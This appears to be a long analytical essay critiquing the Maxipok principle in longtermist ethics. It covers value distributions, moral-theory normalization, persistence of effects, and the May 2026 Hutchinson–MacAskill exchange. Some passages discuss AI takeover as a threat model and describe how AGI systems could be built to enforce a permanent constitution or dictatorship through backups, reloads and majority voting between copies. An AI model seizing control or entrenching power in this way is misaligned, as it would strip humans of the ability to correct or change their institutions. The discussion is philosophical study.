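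Even that would not justify Maxipok. If the lowest possible value is as far below zero as the highest is above it, futures could form three clusters, at the top, at zero and at the bottom. Moving a percentage point of probability from the bottom to zero would then be worth as much as moving one from zero to the top. But futures at the bottom and at zero are both existential catastrophes, so a follower of Maxipok would see no benefit in the first change.

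### When the best is far better than the rest

The other argument for two clusters does not require value to have a ceiling. It starts from the hypothesis that the most efficient use of resources produces far more value per unit than almost all other likely uses. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothesis *Extremity of the Best*, and they call the most efficient product "valorium". If only pleasure matters, for example, valorium might be whatever kind of computer generates the most pleasure per joule. If valorium is thousands of times better than the alternatives, a civilization that makes something else, however pleasant it is to live in, achieves almost nothing compared with one that fills its territory with valorium.

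The precise version of the Extremity of the Best hypothesis compares two averages, both based on how efficiently people are likely to use resources in the future, assuming no early extinction. The first is the average efficiency of uses that are at least 90% as efficient as the very best one. The second is the average efficiency of ordinary good uses, meaning those with positive value that fall short of 90% of the 99.9th percentile. The hypothesis is true if the second average is less than a thousandth of the first.

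The hypothesis can fail if even a small share of resources goes to uses with a sizeable fraction of the best use's value. Suppose 0.5% of resources go to the best use, worth 10,000 per unit, 60% go to uses worth 1, and the rest do nothing or do harm. The ordinary good uses average 1, so the best is 10,000 times better and the hypothesis easily holds. If a further 1% goes to something worth 2,000, a fifth as good as the best, the ordinary average rises to about 34. The best is then only 296 times better, and the hypothesis fails.

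The word "likely" therefore matters, because the relevant comparison is between the best use of matter and what future people might actually choose to make. The best possible arrangement of matter is certainly far better than the typical one, since nearly all possible arrangements are worthless, but nobody will choose arrangements at random.

They also warned against assuming that the hypothesis follows if efficiency has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning extreme values are fairly common. Physics probably limits how much value a unit of resources can produce, since it limits how much computing a unit of energy can do. Some future people will also deliberately aim for the maximum, and perhaps a few will aim for the minimum, which makes values at those extremes more likely.

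The width of the distribution also matters. Suppose the efficiency of the good uses follows a lognormal distribution, which arises when many independent factors multiply together, and that physics caps efficiency at a level only one use in 10,000 would otherwise exceed. If one standard deviation multiplies efficiency by 2.7, the best use is roughly 25 times better than the ordinary ones. This ratio rises to about 270 if a standard deviation multiplies efficiency by 7.4, and to about 1,500 if it multiplies efficiency by 20. All three distributions are heavy-tailed, but only the last passes the test.

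### Evidence from human feelings

If value consists of pleasure, human experience offers some evidence about how much better the best experiences might be than the rest. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss before an epileptic seizure were worth ten years of life. If that is literally true and the bliss lasts five seconds, it is about 60 million times as intense as ordinary life on average.

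Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, looked for more systematic evidence that the range of pleasure and pain people can experience is at least a hundredfold. They used a 2019 survey on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. It asked respondents to recall their most intense pleasures and pains, rate them on a sliding scale from 0 to 10, and say how many times more intense the strongest was than the second strongest. Of the 110 responses, 97 remained after removing likely bots and careless answers. Removing ambiguous or inconsistent answers left 77 each for pleasure and pain.

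The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain, so at least half of the respondents described their strongest experience as at least twice as intense as the next. The middle half of answers ran from 1.5 to 3.5 for pleasure and from 1.5 to 5 for pain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reasoned that if the same ratio holds at each step down from the top, only about six steps separate the strongest experience from one a hundred times weaker, though six doublings come to 64 and seven to 128. They also simulated people who each remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences, and in all three cases the pattern of real answers was closer to a lognormal distribution than to a bell curve.

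These results are suggestive at best. The gap between the top two items in a sample is usually wider than the gaps further down, so counting equal steps exaggerates the range. The respondents also found the questions hard. Of the 77 people in the pleasure sample, 13 scored their second most intense experience higher than their most intense one. The others gave their top two pleasures median scores of 9.6 and 8.5, a ratio of only 1.13. Either people squeeze extreme experiences into the top of a ten-point scale, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspected, or they exaggerate when asked for a ratio. Even a hundredfold range is only a tenth of the range that Extremity of the Best requires.

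Evidence on the other side comes from *Weber's law*, which holds that the smallest change people can notice is a fixed fraction of what they already sense. Someone who can just distinguish 102 grams from 100 can just distinguish 1,020 grams from 1,000. *Pleasant Emotional Feelings Follow One of the Most Basic Psychophysical Laws* (Berkovich and Meiran, 2023) tested whether feelings follow this law too. According to *Intriguing new study reveals positive emotions follow a classical psychophysical law* (Hedrih, 2023), the participants were 34 undergraduates, 29 of them women, who looked at pictures at home and pressed a key to report whether each one felt pleasant or unpleasant.

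The researchers inferred how strong each feeling was from participants' answers and reaction times, not from ratings of strength. They used a model in which evidence for "pleasant" and "unpleasant" builds up until one of them reaches a threshold, and they took faster build-up to mean a stronger feeling. Precision fell as pleasantness rose, as Weber's law predicts, but they found no such pattern for unpleasant feelings.

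The follow-up, *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber's Law* (Berkovich and Meiran, 2024), found that the result depended on the question. When the researchers asked about a "positive feeling", or about positive versus negative ones, pleasant feelings followed the law and unpleasant ones did not. When they asked about a "negative feeling", the results reversed. They concluded that the law holds for whichever feeling people are directly asked about. The participants were again undergraduates, none of them depressed.

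*Beyond Existential Risk* takes such findings as some evidence that extreme pleasures are rare, because it interprets Weber's law as meaning that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Each tenfold increase in whatever causes pleasure would then add only a fixed amount of pleasure. But the logarithmic claim is Gustav Fechner's. Weber's law describes which differences people can detect, and does not determine how strong a sensation feels. Algom (2021), in *The Weber–Fechner Law*, argues that the two laws are logically independent and that the joint name is a mistake.

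Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024) proved in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* that Weber's law is compatible with felt intensity that grows as any power of the stimulus, provided the random noise in the brain's response grows in proportion to the response. In older experiments, the power ranged from about 0.33 for the brightness of a small light to 3.5 for an electric shock to the fingertips. Doubling the light makes it seem about 1.26 times as bright, while doubling the shock makes it feel about 11 times as strong. Weber's law could hold in both cases, so it gives little reason to think that extreme feelings are rare.

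The pictures used in the earlier work could not have produced extreme feelings. *Bumpy ride ahead* (Oz-Cohen, Berkovich and Meiran, 2024) reports that they were rated between 2 and 8 on a nine-point scale of pleasantness. MacAskill and Assadi also noted that pleasure might level off within each kind of experience but differ enormously between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, and either may be vastly better than eating ice cream.

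MacAskill and Assadi also tried thought experiments. In one, you choose between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best experience possible for any being, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,217 times as long as three days, so if you choose the ten years, you are implicitly judging the best possible experience to be less than 1,217 times as good as your own best moments. MacAskill and Assadi thought most people would choose the ten years or be unsure, though they acknowledged that we may just lack imagination.

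This is weaker evidence against Extremity of the Best than it appears, because the hypothesis compares the best use of resources with ordinary uses, not with your best moments. If the best possible experience were 100 times as good as your best moments, and those were 100 times as good as what a typical future civilization produces, you could sensibly choose the ten years even though the best use would exceed the hypothesis's threshold tenfold. Human pleasure may also be a poor guide to what is possible. Evolution made terrible pain easier to cause than great joy, probably because an animal can lose everything in a minute but can rarely gain as much so quickly. Beings designed differently might have joys as intense as our worst pains.

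All this evidence has a larger gap. Efficiency is value per unit of resources, so it depends on how many minds a joule can support as well as on how each one feels. Bostrom's 2003 figures give ten billion biological humans per star, or 10²⁵ simulated minds. If simulated minds are conscious and their lives are as good as ours, using a star to run them is 10¹⁵ times as efficient, even though no one is happier. This doesn't establish Extremity of the Best, because if many civilizations run simulated minds and only some give them the best possible lives, the others are near misses that raise the ordinary average. The answer depends on what future people choose to build, which can't be learned from surveys of present-day pleasures.

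On other theories of value, it is hard to know even what would count as evidence. Suppose that satisfying desires is what matters, and that someone creates a being that wants a certain wonderful life far more than it wants the best human life. Its preferences would be the same whether it gained far more from that life than we gain from ours or would gain less than we do from a life like ours. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, nobody knows how to check whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi recommended agnosticism about the hypothesis, which seems right.

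### Averaging over theories

Someone unsure whether futures form two clusters still has to decide what to do. MacAskill and Assadi first argued that this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy, because averaging a two-cluster distribution with a spread-out one leaves plenty of probability in the middle. But they noted that if the best futures would be far better on the two-cluster theory than on the other, the values of the spread-out futures are close to zero by comparison, and the average has two clusters again.

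Suppose you give each of two theories a 50% chance of being true. On both, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe worth 0. On the first, every surviving future is equally good. On the second, the surviving futures are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The table averages the two distributions for three possible values of the surviving futures on the first theory. "Near zero" and "near the top" mean the lowest and highest tenths of the combined scale. The last two columns compare a project that cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point with one that raises the average value of surviving futures by five points, but only if the second theory is true.

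| Value of good futures on the two-cluster theory | Near zero | Middle | Near the top | Gain from cutting risk | Gain from improving futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 32% | 44% | 0.75 | 2 |
| 500 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.75 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 50.25 | 2 |

When the stakes are equal, a third of the probability lies in the middle and improving futures is the better project. When the two-cluster theory has stakes 100 times as high, none of the probability lies in the middle and cutting risk is 25 times as valuable. The row for 500 shows that Maxipok can be right even when some of the probability is in the middle. Cutting risk becomes the better project once the good futures on the first theory are worth more than 350, when at least a fifth of the probability is still in the middle. A more effective way of improving futures would raise that threshold.

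### Comparing stakes between theories

Those numbers depend on measuring value on two moral theories in the same units. Each theory has its own scale, and philosophers disagree about how to convert between the scales and whether doing so makes sense. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers five methods of conversion. Each sets one quantity to the same size on every theory, counting only outcomes that are physically possible with the resources within reach.

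- *Range* uses the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes.
- *Best-zero* uses the difference between the best outcome and one worth nothing.
- *Worst-zero* uses the difference between the worst outcome and one worth nothing.
- *Variance* uses how widely value varies across outcomes.
- *Standard value* uses the difference between two particular outcomes, such as the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe.

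The choice of method can decide the question. Suppose an ordinary use of resources is worth 1 and the best use 10 on a moderate theory, but 1 and 1,000 on an extreme theory. If the ordinary use has the same value on both theories, as it might under Standard value, the best future is 100 times better on the extreme theory. Under Best-zero, the best future has the same value on both, and the ordinary use is worth a hundredth as much on the extreme theory as on the moderate one.

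Scaling the theories to have equal variance gives an intermediate result. Suppose the values of outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 10 on the moderate theory, while on the extreme theory one outcome in 10,000 is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth almost nothing. Once the standard deviations are equal, the best outcome is worth about 29 times as much on the extreme theory as on the moderate one.

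None of the five methods helps the argument from a ceiling, because MacAskill and Assadi found that the best future is never better on a theory with a reasonably low ceiling than on one without, and on some methods it is worse. They also considered whether less is at stake if there are no objective moral truths, which would give more weight to theories on which societies converge. They did not know how to assess this idea, but argued that objective truths would not guarantee convergence anyway. That leaves Extremity of the Best, which does raise the stakes under Variance and Standard value.

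They object that relying on those two methods leads to fanaticism. Someone who lets a theory dominate because the best use is a thousand times better under that theory should also consider theories under which it is 100,000 or ten billion times better. Even if confidence falls by a factor of ten at each step, the most extreme of these theories would still dominate.

| How many times better the best use is | Confidence | Product |
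|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 90 |
| 100,000 | 0.9% | 900 |
| 10 billion | 0.09% | 9 million |

The least likely theory contributes almost all of the expected value, and one could add a fifth row that would outweigh it. MacAskill and Assadi compared this to the St Petersburg game, a bet whose prize doubles with each coin toss, so that its expected payoff is infinite. They concluded that these methods probably give too much weight to theories with extreme upsides.

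Physical limits do not solve the problem, because they restrict which arrangements of matter are possible but not how valuable the best of them can be under a moral theory. The total would stay finite if confidence fell faster than the stakes rose, but between the third and fourth rows confidence would have to fall by a factor of more than 100,000. It is hard to see what could justify such precise doubts about theories that nobody has worked out. Someone who doesn't want the last row to determine the result can switch to a method such as Best-zero, but this makes the stakes equal and again places futures in the middle of the scale. Even if they accept the last row, they still have to account for a divided universe, where the total value depends on how many stars go to the best use.

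## Whether anything short of catastrophe has permanent effects

A defender of Maxipok can give up Dichotomy and still argue that only catastrophes matter in the long run. Surviving futures may differ enormously in value, but perhaps nothing people do today can permanently move the world from one to another, since later generations rewrite constitutions, empires fall, and people abandon their ancestors' beliefs. If so, the effects of everything except an existential catastrophe *wash out*, meaning they fade until they make no expected difference to the far future.

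Suppose a reform makes this century 10% better, and its effect halves every century after that. Its total benefit is 10% + 5% + 2.5% + …, or a fifth of the value of one century. If the effect instead lasted undiminished for a million centuries, it would be worth 100,000 centuries. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 would add 100 expected centuries to a future of that length, far more than the fading reform is worth and far less than the permanent one.

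### The rule that washing out supports

*Beyond Existential Risk* calls this view "persistence skepticism" and argues that it supports a different rule from Maxipok. If every effect fades unless civilization ends, people who care about the far future should maximize the probability that human-originating civilization survives, a rule MacAskill and Assadi call Max-PS. This rule is narrower than Maxipok, which also aims to prevent existential catastrophes that civilization would survive, such as a permanent tyranny. A consistent persistence skeptic would leave tyranny out because they would expect it to fade.

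The two rules differ most over AI. If AI systems took control from humanity, or even killed everyone, they would probably build a civilization of their own. That civilization would have originated with humans, so Max-PS gives no reason to prevent the takeover. A follower of Max-PS would not work on AI alignment, which Ord ranked as the highest priority in *The Precipice*.

Most people who worry about AI takeover would say that a civilization run by AI would be much worse than ours. They may be right, but this is a claim about the quality of the far future, which persistence skeptics say we cannot predictably influence. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compared AI takeover with the question of whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power this century. He saw no strong reason to think we can judge the long-run effects of an AI takeover but not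 those of American or Chinese dominance.

One possible reason is that human societies resemble one another far more than any of them would resemble a society of machines. But this difference matters in the long run only if the machines keep their alien goals for millions of years. If an AI can preserve goals it acquired by accident for that long, it could presumably also preserve goals that people gave it on purpose.

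Even human extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty. The odds MacAskill and Trammell gave for another species or aliens replacing us imply only about a 25% chance that nobody would. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears.

### A constitution with an AI to enforce it

MacAskill and Assadi thought that lock-in this century was at least as likely as extinction. One way it could happen comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Suppose that a country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever. In the version that Forethought gives, it would take four steps:

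1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI might run the country, or the rulers might design every military and police robot to obey the constitution, consult the AGI in unclear cases and stop anyone from building disloyal robots.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
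4. Reload an original copy from time to time, to check that the working systems still have their original goals after years of learning.

Human institutions have no equivalent of the fourth step. They drift partly because each generation of officials interprets the rules differently, and nobody can ask the founders what they meant. MacAskill compared reloading the AGI to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

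Two rival powers could make permanent changes without either dominating the world, by signing a treaty and building AI systems to enforce it. Each would have to inspect the other's military AI closely enough to confirm that it would obey the treaty. That would take large advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

Exact copying protects the AGI's goals from decay, but what it learns can still change them. Suppose the constitution gives every person one vote, and people can later copy themselves a thousand times in a minute. The AGI can apply the old rule literally, which may produce results its founders would have hated, or it can work out a new meaning for "person". The original copy cannot easily settle the question, because it first has to learn about the new situation, which may change its views too.

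This is a good objection to the idea that a constitution could stay the same for a million years, but lock-in requires less. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count a feature of society as locked in once it has far fewer likely outcomes. A regime that might interpret "person" in any of five ways has still ruled out most of the futures that were open before it took power.

Random behaviour is another worry. A system that makes billions of decisions will sometimes behave abnormally, and one such lapse might corrupt the backups or let a rebellion succeed. Requiring a majority of several copies to agree would help. If three copies each make a mistake 1% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them is wrong only 0.03% of the time. With five copies, the figure is 0.001%. But identical copies share the original's flaws, so voting removes random errors much more reliably than systematic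 ones.

AGI could also remove some of the usual causes of political change. MacAskill imagined Stalin training an AI in the 1950s to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The leader's death would not threaten such a regime. It might not even need secret police, because rulers able to design new minds could create citizens who approve of them.

### From ten years to permanence

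A dictator can make their rule permanent without having the means to do so at the start. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a dictator who is at first secure for only ten years, but uses them to develop ways of holding power for another 20. AGI arrives during those 20 years and makes the regime permanent. MacAskill called this process "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether a dictator with AGI could keep power permanently depends on how quickly the risk of losing it falls. A ruler with a 10% risk of overthrow every decade has a 0.003% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the first period of rule is a decade and each later one is twice as long as the one before, but the risk stays at 10% per period, the ruler has about a 6% chance of surviving the 27 periods needed to pass a billion years. If the risk also halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of never losing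 power is about 81%. Nobody knows which pattern a dictator with AGI would face, though past dictatorships look most like the first.

If the process is possible, political events before AGI could have permanent effects. MacAskill thought that the framers of the US Constitution, one of Beckstead's early examples, might turn out to have locked in some of their values. This would happen if the United States developed superintelligence first and AI systems then enforced institutions based on liberal ideas. The framers intended their principles to outlive them, but they could not have foreseen this.

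### The record of failure

Most attempts to control the future have failed. Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that the effects of our actions have a very strong tendency to fade, often within years. Some of MacAskill's own examples of people entrenching their values support this claim. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. The crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, did achieve its aim, but it is easier to destroy a doctrine than to keep one in force. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

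MacAskill replied that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval, since history could settle into one state as a roulette ball settles into one slot after bouncing unpredictably. Regimes have changed because rulers died, children disagreed with their parents, foreign rivals invaded and new technology upset the balance of power. AGI might end the first two causes, and a single dominant power would have no foreign rivals. New technology would stop upsetting the balance once a civilization had discovered nearly everything there was to discover.

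Hutchinson agreed that immortal rulers would make lock-in more likely. But she pointed out that AI will bring unusually fast technological change, which has overturned earlier arrangements. Both points could be right, since attempts at lock-in early in that period may fail for the usual reasons, while attempts near its end may last. Hutchinson was unsure how far to trust her intuition, since superintelligence would make the world unrecognizable.

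Vasco Grilo raised a different problem in a comment on Hutchinson's post. Even if the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasts forever, the campaigners who won it may have had no permanent effect, because the ban would probably have come without them, by his estimate three to ten years later. Similarly, if every likely winner of a power struggle would write much the same constitution, helping one of them win changes little, even if the constitution is permanent.

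Forethought holds that an effect answers this objection only if it could easily have failed to happen, persists about as long as the effects of extinction would, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. These requirements are close to the four conditions that a commenter put to Beckstead in 2013. Predictability is the hardest to meet. A struggle over who controls the first AGI could go either way and might have permanent results, but it's much harder to say which result would be better a million years later.

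### Stars that are easier to hold than to take

The other proposed mechanism is the defence of territory in space, which needs no AI-enforced constitution. If groups that settle space can hold their territory even against much richer attackers, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi thought this plausible because star systems are very far apart and targets are hard to hit across light years. Defenders could also surround themselves with dust, or threaten to destroy whatever an attacker hoped to gain.

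Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, explained an analysis of this question by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge imagines a war between two civilizations, each controlling its own galaxy, with the galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. The attacker might combine lasers from across its galaxy into a beam of 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker sees its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It would hit stars and planets, because their movements are predictable, but miss habitats that change course at random.

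Projectiles can steer towards a moving target. But even if they travel at 90% of the speed of light, a defender that sees the launch has roughly a quarter of a million years' warning. The defender only has to nudge them off course, which takes far less energy than launching them.

Invasion ships are at an even greater disadvantage because they have to stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an essay pointing out that such ships can't count on equipment at their destination to slow them down, so they must carry fuel for braking. If braking takes nine tonnes of fuel for every tonne of ship, the attacker has to accelerate ten tonnes for each tonne that arrives. The exhaust would also reveal the fleet's position for thousands of years.

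Wiblin said that the defender's advantage grows with distance, so it should be smaller between neighbouring stars. If the stars are four light years apart, the attacker's information and its laser beam take eight years in total to travel, instead of five million. The defender also has to be technologically mature, well prepared and widely dispersed, but the most energy-efficient structures may be fixed around stars and easy to hit. Even with secure borders, a group that holds its territory for a billion years can still change its values and use the territory differently, unless something else prevents that.

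Even so, the first allocation of star systems could matter a great deal. Under a "finders keepers" rule, whoever is most powerful when settlement begins gets most of the stars, while an auction would favour whoever is richest. MacAskill estimated that the Sun emits enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy we can reach beyond it, so the race to settle them could start soon after AGI.

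Hutchinson objected that the first probes launched might not be the first to arrive, because later, faster ones could overtake them. A probe travelling at half the speed of light takes 200 years to reach a star 100 light years away. One travelling at 99% of the speed of light takes 101 years, so it gets there first even if it leaves 98 years later. If the first probe already travels at 99%, a rival has only about a year to launch something faster. For a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, the rival has about 25,000 years. Early launches could therefore determine who owns nearby stars while leaving distant galaxies open for much longer, unless the early settlers also stop their rivals from launching.

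The economist Robin Hanson made a more general objection in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argued that even a power that came to dominate Earth's civilization would meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever" was not at issue. But a billion years is long enough for the choice of values to matter enormously. If Wiblin's account is right, the aliens might also find it very hard to take over a galaxy that is already occupied.

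### Whether survival is permanent

The idea that extinction is special assumes that if people prevent it this century, civilization will have a long future. Hutchinson noted that if humans died out a few decades later anyway, the effect of saving them now would not last either. The philosopher David Thorstad worked out how much this matters in *High risk, low reward*.

His simplest model gives each century that civilization survives the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Let W be the expected value of the future. There is a 1 − r chance of surviving the present century, which yields v and then the same prospect again. So

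W = (1 − r)(v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r)/r.

With a 20% risk per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody removes all of this century's risk but cannot affect later centuries. The future is then worth v + W, and the gain is

(v + W) − (1 − r)(v + W) = r(v + W) = r × v/r = v.

The gain is exactly one century, whatever the risk, because a higher risk makes the effort more likely to save the future but shortens that future by the same proportion. At a risk of 20%, the effort has a 20% chance of saving a future worth five centuries, and at 1%, it has a 1% chance of saving a future worth 100 centuries.

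Removing only a fraction f of this century's risk gains fv, where v is the value of one century. Thorstad found that other changes to the model raise the gain less than one might expect. Lowering the risk from 20% to 18% in every century, for ever, still gains only five-ninths of a century's value. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable raises the gain more, but mainly when risk is low. If the value of successive centuries grows quadratically, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present-day centuries when the risk per century is 20%, and 49,950 when it is 0.2%.

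The gain also becomes large if the danger is temporary. Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to s. A future with the lower risk is worth v(1 − s)/s, so removing this century's risk gains

v[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first part is never more than one century. The second can be very large, but only if N is small and s is tiny. The table gives the total gain, in centuries, when the risk starts at 20%.

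| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (never falls) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 16 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 83 | 28 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 1,600 | 820 | 269 | 30 | 1.0 |

(Thorstad's own table is for cutting the risk by a tenth, which gains a tenth as much. His text gives one of those gains as 160 centuries, but the formula and table give 16.)

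Thorstad doubted that risk would fall so far, so soon. Hopes that humanity will grow wiser are too vague to justify a fall from 20% to a fraction of 1%. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord put all natural risks together at one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease could probably reach a colony on Mars. Another argument, from economics, is that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replied that this argument treats consumption as the source of danger, when the worst risks come from new technology, and assumes that societies spend their money optimally.

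He left out the possibility that AI ends the danger, perhaps by putting civilization under a single power able to manage every risk, because he thought it raised too many questions for one paper. Yet this may be the most likely way to reach the bottom row of the table, and a regime that could hold the risk at 0.01% per century for millions of years would also be a very strong case of lock-in. Ben Millwood, another commenter on Hutchinson's post, made a similar point about space: if spreading out protects humanity from extinction, it may also protect our ideas and social structures. Millwood accepted that someone could still reasonably believe that only survival lasts, but they would have to explain why the things that keep humanity safe in the long run preserve nothing else.

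Background risk is also no reason to favour survival over lasting improvements, because the length of the future multiplies both gains equally. If the risk is 20% per century and never falls, removing it for this century raises the future's expected value from four centuries to five. If the risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries, the value rises from about 641 centuries to 801. Both are gains of a quarter, which making every century 25% better would also achieve. Later risks therefore strengthen only the case for helping people now.

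Eric Schwitzgebel argued in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that we cannot be justified in believing that anything we can do now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion years from now. To show how easy it is to invent stories about the far future, he supposed that a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone but frightens any survivors into cutting extinction risk from 2% to 1.9% a century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is then 13.3% without the war and 14.0% with it. He thought that we lack good means of judging such stories, including the usual one about preventing extinction, and he was not recommending war. If he is right, Maxipok cannot be defended on the grounds that other effects wash out, because the effects of preventing extinction wash out too.

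### The exchange of May 2026

Hutchinson published her post on 19 May 2026 because she had noticed longtermists shifting their focus from extinction to dangers such as extreme concentration of power, and she wasn't sure they had good reasons. She still had a strong intuition that extinction was a clear case of lock-in and that little else was. But she had come to think she was treating both claims as too absolute, since values might persist, and preventing extinction once might not prevent it for good. She was inclined to give other dangers somewhat more weight than before, though she worried that she was partly deferring to the mood of the community.

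MacAskill replied the next day, putting the chance that an event by 2100 "prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars" at less than 1%, and the chance that one "meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation" at more than 50%. He said that requiring the effect on long-term value to be predictable would lower the second estimate, but not by enough to change his view.

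The first estimate is so low because very few disasters would count. MacAskill expected AI systems to settle space in essentially every case where they took power from humanity, and he thought another species would probably replace us if a pandemic killed everyone. One commenter asked whether he had allowed for mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses) or other destructive technologies that people might invent in the next 75 years.

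MacAskill also thought that if AI disempowered humanity, the chance that the human species would still exist after 2100 was above 50% and perhaps 80% or more. Sustaining today's entire civilization would take about one ten-trillionth of the solar system's resources, so humans might survive if even a tiny fraction of the AI systems cared slightly about them. Another commenter found the arguments for extinction in that situation quite compelling.

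The two probabilities alone cannot settle priorities, which also depend on how much is at stake in each event and how easily people can influence it. If the probabilities are exactly 1% and 50%, losing everything in the rarer event is as bad in expectation as losing 2% of the future's value in the more likely one. So if typical lock-ins would change the future's value by less than 2%, the rarer event would still be the larger problem.

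The comparison is also a better argument against Max-PS than against Maxipok. An AI takeover that left a worthless future would be an existential catastrophe, but MacAskill counts it in his second event rather than his first. Replacing the 1% with Ord's one-in-six estimate for all existential catastrophes makes the second event only three times as likely as the catastrophes, and it includes some of them. Other lock-ins would then have to change the future's value by at least a third, on average, to matter as much as the catastrophes.

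## 2026: the defence of Maxipok as a practical heuristic

Forethought posted its summary of the paper on the EA Forum on 20 January 2026. The main reply came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who in 2024 had proposed good reflective governance as a second target alongside survival. He argued that people should judge a heuristic like Maxipok by how often it guides them well compared with rival rules. He didn't defend Dichotomy in the form MacAskill and Assadi attacked, or deny that Maxipok sometimes gives the wrong answer.

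Bostrom's description of the rule as "at best" a rule of thumb supports this reading. Cotton-Barratt distinguished the heuristic from what he called "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone who pursues the impartial good by weighing consequences should adopt the rule as a guiding principle. He thought the strong claim was false, but conceded that Bostrom sometimes seems to support it and that other people have used the rule that way. He thought the heuristic might still be valuable, and worried that conflating the two would make the heuristic harder to discuss.

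A single counterexample refutes a rule that allows no exceptions, but to judge a heuristic we have to add up its mistakes. Suppose a foundation faces 100 decisions. Maxipok picks the best option in 95 of them and loses 2 units of value in each of the other five, so it loses 10 in all. Calculating case by case loses half a unit per decision to staff time and errors, or 50 in all, so the foundation should follow the rule. But if one of the five mistakes loses 60 units instead of 2, the rule's total loss rises to 68 and the foundation should calculate.

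How badly a rule goes wrong therefore matters more than how often. A strong world government that permanently made civilization 5% worse would be one very large mistake, and a long record of good advice about smaller matters might not make up for it. This is a reason to examine the highest-stakes decisions most closely, as MacAskill and Assadi did.

Bostrom himself worked on a different question in 2026. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes his working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in which he considers what is best for people who already exist and makes a mathematical case for cautious acceleration. When a critic attacked this choice of moral view online, Bostrom answered that his papers of 2002, 2003 and 2013 had mostly worked out what follows from an impersonal view, and that exploring the consequences of different theoretical positions is healthy. The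 remark fits a modest reading of Maxipok as advice for people who hold an impersonal view, but it doesn't address whether it is good advice for them.

### Finding the better action

MacAskill and Assadi state Maxipok precisely as the claim that, in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the paper openly substitutes this for Bostrom's wording, but he was not sure he would have accepted it even when he generally believed in Maxipok. To refute the precise version, it is enough to show that there is one excellent action with little effect on existential risk. Before giving up the rule, Cotton-Barratt wanted "not just an existence proof, but practical guidelines for finding better things".

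Suppose a foundation can fund either a safety project worth 1 unit of value or one of 1,000 reforms. One reform is worth 100 units and the rest are worth nothing, but nobody has done the research to find out which is which. A reform picked at random is worth 0.1 units on average, so the foundation should choose the safety project, even though one of the reforms is a hundred times better. If research narrowed the list to 50 candidates, a random pick would be worth 2 units on average, and the foundation should switch.

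MacAskill and Assadi have a partial answer, because their version is about expected value. If nobody can identify the good reform, each of the 1,000 has an expected value of only 0.1, and none of them refutes the precise claim. To refute it, they need an action that looks better on the available evidence. They name candidates, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, but they don't estimate the value of any of them.

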